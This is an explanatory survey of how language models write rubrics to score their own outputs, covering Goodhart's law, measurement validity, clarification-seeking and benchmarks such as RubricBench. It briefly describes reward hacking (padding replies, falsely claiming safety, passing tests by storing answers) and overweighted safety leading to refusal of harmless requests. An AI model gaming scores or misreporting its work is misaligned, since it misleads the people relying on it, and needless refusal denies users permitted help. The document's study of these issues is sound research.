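# Self-generated objectives: language models that turn a fuzzy goal into a score and grade their own work by it

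## What it means for a model to write its own objective

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to raise or lower. Engineers call it a loss when they want it to fall and a reward when they want it to rise, and changing the sign turns one into the other. People usually write the objective, which works as long as someone can state what they want as a number, but often nobody can. A person who wants a good novel or a useful research plan has a fuzzy goal, an outcome that people can often recognise but have not defined precisely enough to compute.

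A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then follow instructions. Given a vague request, it can list what a good answer should contain and then grade its own answer against that list. The list is in effect an objective that the model has written for itself. It is harder to tell whether the resulting score reflects what the person wanted.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn such a number into a change of behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that maps a temperature to a switch setting is the policy. It starts out more or less random, and over many rounds the updates favour whatever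 earned more reward, until the rule heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone. With a language model, the model itself is the policy, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, and a single reward usually arrives for a whole reply. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ (the model's adjustable numbers) that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

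where $x$ is a prompt from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a reply that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, and $s$ is the score. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The optimisation machinery is fairly standard by now. Most of the trouble sits inside $s$.

A rubric is one way to specify $s$. It lists criteria, each a single checkable requirement, and a second model (or the same one again) judges the reply against them. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on improving model-written rubrics, uses the simplest version, in which the judge returns 1 or 0 for each of $m$ criteria and the reward is the share that the reply passes.

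$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(x,y,c_i)$$

Other rubrics weight each criterion and allow partial marks. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, expect a rubric to have explicit wording, a clear structure, criteria that do not overlap, and checks that different graders could reproduce.

Lambert reprints an example in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. The rubric has five hard rules, such as a count of exactly five artefacts, and five looser principles, such as clarity and engaging language. If all ten criteria have equal weight, a reply that meets every hard rule and three of the principles scores 0.8. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that may not match the curator's goal. Here, none of the criteria mentions obscurity, so five world-famous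 artefacts could earn full marks even though the curator wanted obscure ones.

### Three things people call a loss function

People use "loss function" for three different things when they talk about models writing their own. The first is the formula used to update the weights. When a language model first learns from raw text, this is the negative log-probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and the training code adjusts the weights to reduce it. The second is a score for choosing or revising outputs, which leaves the weights unchanged. For example, a system might generate sixteen drafts, score them and keep the best. The third, looser meaning is the goal itself, as in "we need a loss function for good novels".

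A model said to "write its own loss function" usually writes only the rubric for scoring replies, not the formula that updates the weights. A judge's score for a finished reply is a number without a gradient, so the training code can't use it directly to work out which way to move each weight. Engineers write the algorithm that converts scores into weight updates, which make replies that scored well more probable and the others less so.

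The loose usage does more harm. Suppose someone claims that a loss function is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. The claim could mean that the system gets a low loss only if it has written a good novel. It could also mean that, in an idealised mathematical version of the problem, the loss is lowest for texts that readers would rightly call good novels. Or it could mean that training with this loss, in a particular set-up, produces a model that writes good novels on request.

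Any of these can hold without the others. A loss might be low for every good novel but equally low for a thousand bad ones. It might be written without flaws but run on a computer where the system can overwrite the stored result. It might rank novels perfectly but give an early model nothing to learn from, because all the model's attempts score the same. Lambert notes that a problem a model always solves, or never solves, gives the training algorithm no signal. Training on a loss shapes the model but does not in itself give it the *aim* of lowering that loss; the model may end up pursuing something else, or nothing.

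Computing the novel score properly would also be slow. Several people would have to read and rate each book, and some of what makes a novel great may only show years later. In practice, developers would train another model to predict the ratings, and would then be optimising a prediction of people's opinions about a novel. Alignment researchers disagree about whether to keep using the term "aligned" loss functions. Those who keep it use it to distinguish a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour from a model that learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward. That distinction seems useful, though it can be explained without the term.

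### From goal to optimisation

Turning a wish into a changed output involves five parts: the goal, the criteria, the score, the judgement and the optimisation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) formalises nearly the same process, with separate symbols for the policy, a set of general principles, a rubric generator, a judge, and a rule that combines the judge's marks. It has no symbol for the person's goal; the general principles come closest. This omission is reasonable, since nobody has written the fuzzy goal down, but it means that a system can work exactly as the formalism describes and still serve a misread goal.

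The model can misread the goal. The curator may need objects that other museums will lend, and may not have thought to mention it. The criteria can also be vague or leave something out, like the missing line on obscurity. On broad qualities such as helpfulness, Shan and Shao report only moderate agreement between rubric scores and human consensus, even when the rubric describes each level of performance (a Kendall's τ of 0.3 to 0.4, a rank correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation). The model can also weight the criteria badly when it combines the marks into a score. Only one of the curator's ten criteria mentions accuracy, so under equal weights an invented artefact might lower the score by just a tenth of the total. If safety has too much weight, however, the best-scoring policy refuses harmless requests.

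At the judgement link, the judge can misread the reply or the criterion, or favour writing that resembles its own. If the judge is also in training, it may come to apply an unchanged sentence differently. Shan and Shao count this as one cause of what they call semantic drift, and propose to measure the drift on a fixed set of replies:

$$\mathrm{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c_k,x,y),\; s_0(c_k,x,y)\big)$$

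Here $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores for criterion $c_k$ at the start and at step $t$. This diagnostic is sensible but so far only a proposal.

Optimisation then exploits errors in the earlier steps. Replies grow longer because longer replies are graded as more complete, or the model claims to have ensured safety when it hasn't. Reward hacking means raising the score without getting closer to the goal, or while moving away from it.

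One model may fill a single role in this chain or all of them. *Self-scoring* covers the cases where the policy, or a copy of it, writes the criteria, acts as judge, or both. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps the rubric writer and judge as separate roles and rewards them when the judge, using the rubric, picks the reply that preference labels mark as better. Those labels are an external check, meaning evidence about quality that the scored model did not produce. Self-rewarding language models, which train on grades they give their own answers, fill most or all of the roles themselves. A model that fills every role is likely to overlook the same things when judging as it did when writing the criteria. Shan and Shao warn that updating rubrics and policy together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

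### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Several different mechanisms hide in that sentence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, takes four from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

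- Regressional: the score is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks for lucky error.
- Extremal: the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range and stops tracking it at the extremes that optimisation reaches.
- Causal: score and goal go together without one producing the other. Careful writers may write longer answers, but padding an answer does not make it careful. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as a case where intervening on one may leave the other untouched.
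- Adversarial: someone has a reason to game the proxy, and does.

The extremal kind causes the most trouble for anyone testing a new rubric. *Embedded Agency* points out that a proxy can look fine under weak optimisation and fail under strong optimisation, often with little warning. A trial on a few dozen replies is therefore weak evidence of how the rubric will hold up over ten thousand training steps. The paper also describes a partial remedy called quantilising, which means drawing at random from the best-scoring fraction $f$ of what some trusted source would produce, instead of taking the top option. If the score overrates that source's ordinary output by $c$ on average, it overrates the drawn option by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c = 0.02$ and $f = 0.1$, this limit is 0.2. If $f$ is reduced to 0.001, the limit rises to 20, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

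In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not especially rare, optimising the measure can harm the goal. The designer of a rubric for a fuzzy goal does not know that distribution.

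Lambert stresses that over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy only approximates the goal. He reproduces a result from Anthropic researchers, who split preference data in half and trained one reward model (a model that predicts which reply people would prefer) on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other. This probably understates the problem, since both reward models learned from the same kind of label and would miss any fault that the labels share.

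### Tasks with a mechanical check and tasks without one

Some tasks have results that can be checked with little room for dispute. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract its answer and compare it with 77. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof, and a test suite runs a program on known inputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains on results like these, mostly without a learned reward model. Lambert reports that many developers also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because these rewards are harder to over-optimise.

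Exact tests are harder to game than inexact ones, though not impossible. Lambert's sample tests for a Fibonacci function check only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a program that stored those three answers and computed nothing would pass. The tests determine exactly whether the program returns the right answers for those inputs, but passing them is still a proxy for doing what the user wanted.

Most requests have no such check. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, describes a rubric reward as open to inspection but not deterministically verifiable. The paper reports training a small Qwen model on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, then testing it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Eight of nine instruction types held steady or improved, with the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, in punctuation. This is modest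 external evidence, and it bears on the parts of instruction-following that a program can check. In the curator's request, a program can count the five artefacts, but a judge has to decide whether the reply conveys a sense of mystery.

Rubrics written by models are a recent answer to that second kind of criterion. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play, and from 2019 researchers applied the same idea to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 fitted a reward model to human comparisons on 33,000 prompts. In the same year Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model for part of the labelling, having it criticise and compare answers by principles that people had written. Developers then used verifiable rewards to train the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. But as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, these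 rewards need a clear ground truth, and researchers turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks that lack one. Lambert dates the growth of this work to late 2024 and 2025. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, often only partly documented. Model labels appeal partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts one human preference label at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Buying more labels averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias.

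## Settling what the goal means before measuring it

A stated goal can usually be measured in more than one way. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) found that even an instruction as clear as "Open the cabinet drawer" wasn't clear enough. They wanted to train simulated robots without human feedback, so they had GPT-4 propose a reward function, trained a robot on it, and had GPT-4 rank written summaries of the robot's attempts from best to worst. Where the reward function ordered the attempts differently, they adjusted its parameters to fit the ranking.

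In one batch of three attempts to open a drawer, the readings for how far it had moved were 0.0088, 0.0510 and 0.0651. GPT-4 ranked the attempts in that order, putting the least-opened drawer first. It treated "open" as a yes-or-no state that all three attempts had reached, and ranked them by how close the gripper was to the drawer and how well it lined up. The person wanted the drawer opened as far as possible. Adding "as much as possible" to the instruction removed the ambiguity, and Zeng and colleagues use that wording in their task descriptions for drawers, cabinet doors and scissors.

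Other robotics researchers have measured the same task differently. In a sample of model-written code from *Text2Reward* (2023), the drawer counts as open once it passes a target position. *LIMT* (2024) takes a fully open drawer as the goal and adds a reward for progress towards it. A robot could score perfectly on one of these measures and fail another.

The person who gave the drawer instruction knew what they wanted but didn't realise they needed to state one of the requirements. Other goals are vague for different reasons. A request to work out the cost of a loan may just be missing a fact, such as the interest rate. The museum curator's aims may conflict, because obscure artefacts may draw fewer visitors, and no fact settles how many visitors the curator should give up for obscurity. Two experienced curators with the same information may also disagree about what makes an exhibit mysterious.

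Asking for a fact solves only the loan problem. When a requirement is unstated, someone first has to think of the right question ("how far?"). When aims conflict, someone has to decide how to trade them off, and when people disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. A language model can write a confident rubric in all of these cases, and the rubric may not show which decision the model skipped.

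### Constructs, reliability and validity

In the social sciences, a construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers operationalise it by tying it to things they can observe, such as income or test scores, which always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to confuse the construct with its measure. "A good answer" is a construct, and a rubric is one way to operationalise it.

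A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, even on different days. It is valid to the extent that it captures what its designer intended. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who was rated by a model based on changes in his students' test results. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure looks unreliable.

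A measure can also be reliable but wrong. Some American health systems used predicted care costs to identify the patients with the greatest care needs. Adding up the same bills twice gives the same total, so a cost measure can be highly reliable. But costs also depend on a patient's access to care. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. Black patients made up only 18% of those whom one such model picked for extra help.

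Problems with reliability and validity also have different remedies. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that an unreliable measure may rest on a sound idea of the construct and need only better proxies. Averaging a model judge's repeated marks helps only with reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. One of its tests is content validity, which is whether the measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct. The curator's rubric fails this test because it has no line on obscurity.

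Another test, convergent validity, is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement can be falsely reassuring if nobody has validated the other measures. For example, crime-risk scores that count arrests as crimes will tend to agree with one another because they share that assumption. Two model judges could likewise agree only because their training was similar.

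### People find their criteria by grading

All this assumes that somebody can describe the construct. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often can't do this fully until they see some output. They gave nine practitioners, all experienced in building products on language models, a tool called EvalGen and up to 40 minutes to check how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out and described well-known entities in 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, the participants edited them and marked answers good or bad, and the tool kept the version of each check that best matched their marks.

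Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was, just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

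Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It is a problem for anyone who plans to write the rubric first and optimise afterwards, because people need criteria to grade but work out what their criteria are by grading. Participants could also agree on the wording of a rule and mean different things by it. Every participant had a rule against hashtags, but if a tweet said "#Nike", one wanted "Nike" left out and another wanted it kept without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the hash character and suited only the second participant.

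Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the answers in front of them, and a new model will produce different answers. A study of nine experts in one short session can't show whether they are right. The results are somewhat encouraging for model-written criteria, though, because eight of the nine experts were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions reflected what they wanted. People may recognise a requirement more easily than they can list it.

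### When competent people disagree

Grading more answers may help one person settle on criteria, but a second expert may still mark the same answer differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Each case combined a conversation, a model's reply and one of 34 criteria, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They marked the criterion as "met" 77% of the time. Two graders marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. HealthBench's developers reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model grader. Those figures are probably lower than the raw share of unanimous cases because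 they give "met" and "not met" equal weight.

Some physicians are more lenient than others, but that explains only 2.4% of the variance in marks. The choice of criterion explains 15.8% of the variance in marks but at most 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree, so rewriting the rubric would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

Physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in each conversation. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, against 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Some apparent disagreement between experts may therefore come from missing information. However, the labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. About 94% of cases had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so a split could reflect a real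 difference of opinion or a physician who would have answered differently the next day.

Agreement also depends on which model's answers the experts grade. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared how groups of 90 and 45 physicians graded 23 model runs' replies to 250 cases. Agreement between the groups fell below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in about 6% of cases for the three models they agreed on most, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Graders may therefore apply a rubric consistently to one model's answers but find it much harder to apply to another's.

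More information can't settle some disagreements. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. When the underlying rates differ between groups, a tool like this can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this dispute is about what fairness means, and that debating it through formulas hides the choice from the people it affects. They ask designers to state which meaning a measure uses. Doing so in a rubric wouldn't settle the argument, but readers could at least see which meaning the score is based on.

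### When the person is wrong about the agent

A person can also have a clear goal and write the wrong reward because they misunderstand the agent or its surroundings. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, build a formal account of misspecified rewards on this idea. People choose a reward, in their view, because they expect it to produce certain behaviour. Each expectation puts a limit on how often the agent visits some set of states $S_e$. A policy $\pi$ meets it when

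$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) \;\bowtie\; k$$

where $x^{\pi}(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$ (later visits count for less), $\bowtie$ is a relation such as $=$ or $>$, and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. "Never go there" becomes $= 0$, and "get there at some point" becomes $> 0$. A reward is misspecified if every policy that the person expects from it would meet all their expectations in the task as they picture it, but some optimal policy in the real task breaks one.

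Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward works both in the world as a person believes it to be and in the real one. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor has the switches mixed up. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. The proof relies on rewards being attached to actions, so the supervisor can't reward the end states, where the agent can no longer act. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state directly, the mix-up would do no harm. That seems a good reason to score outcomes where possible, rather than the steps a person expects to lead to them.

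The drawer case fits this account fairly well. "Open the drawer" is enough for a listener who fills in "all the way", and the person wrongly expected GPT-4 to do the same.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also give an algorithm that works backwards from the stated reward. Using the person's picture of the task, it finds the states that no optimal plan would visit, which the person may want the agent to avoid, and those that every optimal plan would visit, which the person may want it to reach. It then searches for a plan in the real task that avoids the first set and reaches the second, and asks the person only about states that prevent such a plan. On grid puzzles of up to 12 by 12 squares, it needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the puzzle. The comparison method, a modified form of inverse reward design, treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It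 asked no questions and broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

This comparison makes the new algorithm look better than it is. Mechergui and Sreedharan removed the older method's compute-heavy inference step, and they gave their own algorithm truthful answers and an exact copy of the person's mistaken beliefs. A language model has to guess those beliefs from a few lines of text.

### Ways to narrow a goal

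Clarifying questions take little effort when the system knows what to ask. Worked examples can convey requirements that nobody has put into words, but they leave open which features matter. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a person who tells a robot to "stay away" in a scene with a laptop, a table and a human. The instruction doesn't specify what to avoid, and a demonstrated movement alone doesn't show which feature mattered. The method uses a language model to complete the vague instruction from the demonstration, which lets the robot work out that the person meant the laptop.

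Demonstrations need someone who can do the task well, while pairwise choices only need someone who can recognise the better of two attempts. Zeng and colleagues note that a system trained on ranked, imperfect attempts may outperform the person who made them. The drawback is the number of comparisons required. A choice also doesn't show *how much* better the preferred attempt was, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

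Comparisons often fit several objectives. Zeng and colleagues found that different sets of reward parameters could fit the rankings equally well, and chose the set nearest to the current one to keep the reward stable. A system could instead keep all the candidates and look for a choice that would distinguish them. Suppose the goal is to open a drawer, and "open" could mean open at all, at least 90% open, or open as far as possible. If the person prefers a fully open drawer to a half-open one, this counts against the first reading but fits the other two. Asking the person to choose between 92% and 100% open would help distinguish those. Keeping several candidates takes more work than settling on one rubric at the start, but an early misreading does less damage.

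### Whether models ask

Models often don't ask what an unclear goal means, even when asking would narrow it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions alone, the models nearly always answered them. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, sought clarification on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions, and models asked even less often when given Wikipedia passages.

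The gap is real but may be smaller than it looks, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which inflates their apparent awareness, and because the set-up called for a direct answer. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for answering rather than for admitting doubt, though they didn't test this. Compared with people, the models under-reported ambiguity of *scope*, which is relevant to rubrics. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent or a single battle. The drawer instruction was unclear in a similar way.

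Newer models working as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools, vary widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on underspecified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which point a wrong assumption may already have shaped much of it.

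Asking more often may not help much on its own. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect when a conversation lacked the information needed for an answer. They used the probe to decide when a model should question a simulated user. Task success came within 0.08 of what the same set-up achieved with the correct labels, so better detection could add little. Yet across four open-weight models, using the probe didn't reliably beat letting the model answer as usual. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how models use a clarification once they have it.

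That affects estimates of how much asking a question helps. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on underspecified tasks, counts only explicit requests to the user as asking, and excludes stopping and doubts the agent keeps private. If an agent asks, the benchmark replaces its result with a reference result from the same model's runs on the fully specified task. This assumes that the user answers completely and that the model makes full use of the answer. Kamiński and colleagues' evidence suggests that the assumption about the model is too generous, so estimates of this kind probably overstate the benefit of asking.

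## Having the model write the criteria

A model that writes a rubric without asking questions has to guess whatever the request leaves out. Some systems reduce the guessing by applying one fixed list of principles to every request, as Anthropic's Constitutional AI did. Shan and Shao describe such a list as a prior, a general belief about what matters, and a rubric for one request as that belief updated for that request. Most of the recent methods have the model write a new rubric for each request, and they differ mainly in what else the model is given.

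### What the model has to work from

The simplest method is to give the model only the request and have it list yes-or-no checks for everything the person asked for or implied. *OpenRubrics* (2025), which builds on earlier work that used rubrics as training rewards, sorts the checks into hard rules and principles, as in the curator's rubric. The hard rules are in the request, but it gives little information about the principles, so the model tends to fall back on ones that suit almost any task, such as clarity and completeness.

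*RubricRAG* (2026) compared rubrics written this way with human ones on three benchmarks. The wording overlapped very little, and a model judge rated their similarity as only moderate. Adding a few example rubrics to the prompt helped slightly. Using rubrics retrieved for similar requests as the examples helped most.

A second method starts from a reference answer and turns each important point in it into a check. This suits questions with more or less one good answer. But for the curator's request, a reference list of five artefacts might become five criteria that each name one artefact, and an equally good selection of five others would then score zero. Reference answers can also be weaker than they look. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that HealthBench's expert-written answers don't score highly on its own expert-written rubrics, so they used the answers only as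 examples.

Contrastive methods show the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and ask what separates them. OpenRubrics does this with pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *CDRRM* (2026) first profiles each answer, then has a model write a short rubric that explains the difference, and discards rubrics that fail a consistency check. Comparing answers helps avoid criteria that both answers meet, which are no use for choosing between them. A model that only has to describe a good answer will write many such criteria. But contrastive methods need to be told which answer is better, usually by a human preference label or by assuming that a stronger model wrote the better one. The two answers also differ in many ways that don't matter, and the model may write a criterion about one of them.

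### Changing the question to suit the rubric

Some requests may be too open for any rubric. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to explain machine learning, which has so many good answers that a rubric must either be vague or reject most of them. Their method, built for training, rewrites the question and then writes a rubric for the new version.

Four strong "teacher" models answer the original question. A model then extracts key points from their answers, picks one or two, and writes a realistic scenario in which they are the core of the correct answer. One original question was how to do machine learning trading. In the rewritten version, a trader's model was 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading, and the trader processed all the historical data before setting some aside for testing. The rubric requires the answer to identify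 that information from the future leaked into training.

A model writes the rubric by comparing a teacher's answer with one from the policy being trained and turning the gaps into criteria. A final filter keeps only questions with a policy pass rate between 20% and 50%, so that the scores vary enough to train on.

The key points matter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also told a model to narrow each question without giving it any key points. A question about safe testosterone levels became one about the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline, and the rubric required an exact figure from it. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so the rubric couldn't distinguish between them. With key points, the question became a case about a powerlifter with a high morning reading, and 10 of the 13 criteria passed some answers and failed others. The paper's other two cases show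 the same pattern, though three cases are only an illustration.

The criteria should contain the facts needed for grading. "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding" is easier to check than "gives an accurate explanation", because the judge needs no knowledge of physics. Judges agreed more on criteria that stated the facts (an average Cohen's κ, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.72 against 0.61), but the comparison included only 59 criteria that didn't state them. However, if the model writes a false fact into the rubric, the judge will grade answers by it.

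Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the full method. Its score on the difficult requests of ArenaHard, a benchmark where a model compares answers, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6, and rubrics based on the teacher's answer alone, with no contrast, left it at 71.1. These comparisons support both the rewriting and the contrast, but the size of the gain depends on the grader: in later runs graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 2.6 points instead of 5.5. The model also got slightly worse at following exact instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

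Rewriting works for training because developers can choose their questions. The curator still needs a rubric for the request they actually made.

### RubricBench

A better-trained model is only indirect evidence that its rubrics measured what people wanted. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by keeping the judge the same and changing only the rubric.

They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets where people had marked one answer as better. They kept pairs that were hard for at least one of three reasons: the request had many requirements, stated or unstated, the worse answer looked better, or the reasoning contained errors that didn't show in the final answer. A worse answer counted as looking better if it was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. For each request, two annotators independently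 wrote criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each judge picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of its choices that matched the human preference.

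| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a rubric, two judges scored below the 50% expected from chance, probably because so many of the worse answers look better. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points by writing its own rubric, but the other judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5. Switching to the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points for every judge, even the strongest.

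More computation didn't help much. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. With rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 58.0% to 58.2%. Yet Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, and 85.3% with eight.

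Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with the human lists, using a Qwen model to find matches. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human one. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from broad criteria that people have selected.

The gap was widest on safety, which makes up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs. Judges using generated rubrics picked the preferred answer in 25% to 39% of these pairs, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human rubrics. In one pair, the user asks for a grotesque, fetishistic description of a real singer. The generated rubric has criteria for including the requested details but none about refusing, so the refusal loses.

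### Two verdicts the wrong way round

The safety example is one of several where the generated rubric favours the worse answer. In another, someone asks for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format "to handle all the cases". The human rubric requires the answer to admit that covering every case isn't realistic, say which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle every case, and to use specific software libraries and a specific design pattern that the user never asked for. One answer explains why full coverage is impossible and converts a subset of queries. The human rubric favours that answer, but the generated rubric favours another, which offers a partial converter and claims that it handles everything.

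Like the loan example, the savings request gives no interest rate. The whole request is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". One answer asks for the rate, and the other calculates a result with an assumed 3%. The human rubric requires an answer to identify the missing information, ask for it, and avoid calculating from guesses. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right under whatever rate the answer assumes, so the answer that asks for the rate fails because it contains no arithmetic.

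In both cases the rubric accepts the request as written and checks how completely the answer carries it out. Models already tend to answer ambiguous questions instead of asking what they mean. Training a model on rubrics like the one for the savings question would probably raise its score while making it ask even less often.

The human verdict on the savings question is also open to dispute. Many people would prefer an answer that works through an example at 3%, labels the rate as an assumption and asks for the real one. That answer would score lower under the human rubric, which discourages any specific calculation from guessed numbers.

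### Misapplying a good rubric

Even with human-written rubrics, the best accuracy in these tests was about 85%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to ambiguity in people's preferences and partly to judges that misapply correct criteria. In one programming task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide this, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another judge treated mandatory requirements as ordinary points and picked an answer that met four of five, although it named a fictional quarterback when the task required a real one. In a third task, two answers passed every check, and the judge added a new criterion to break the tie.

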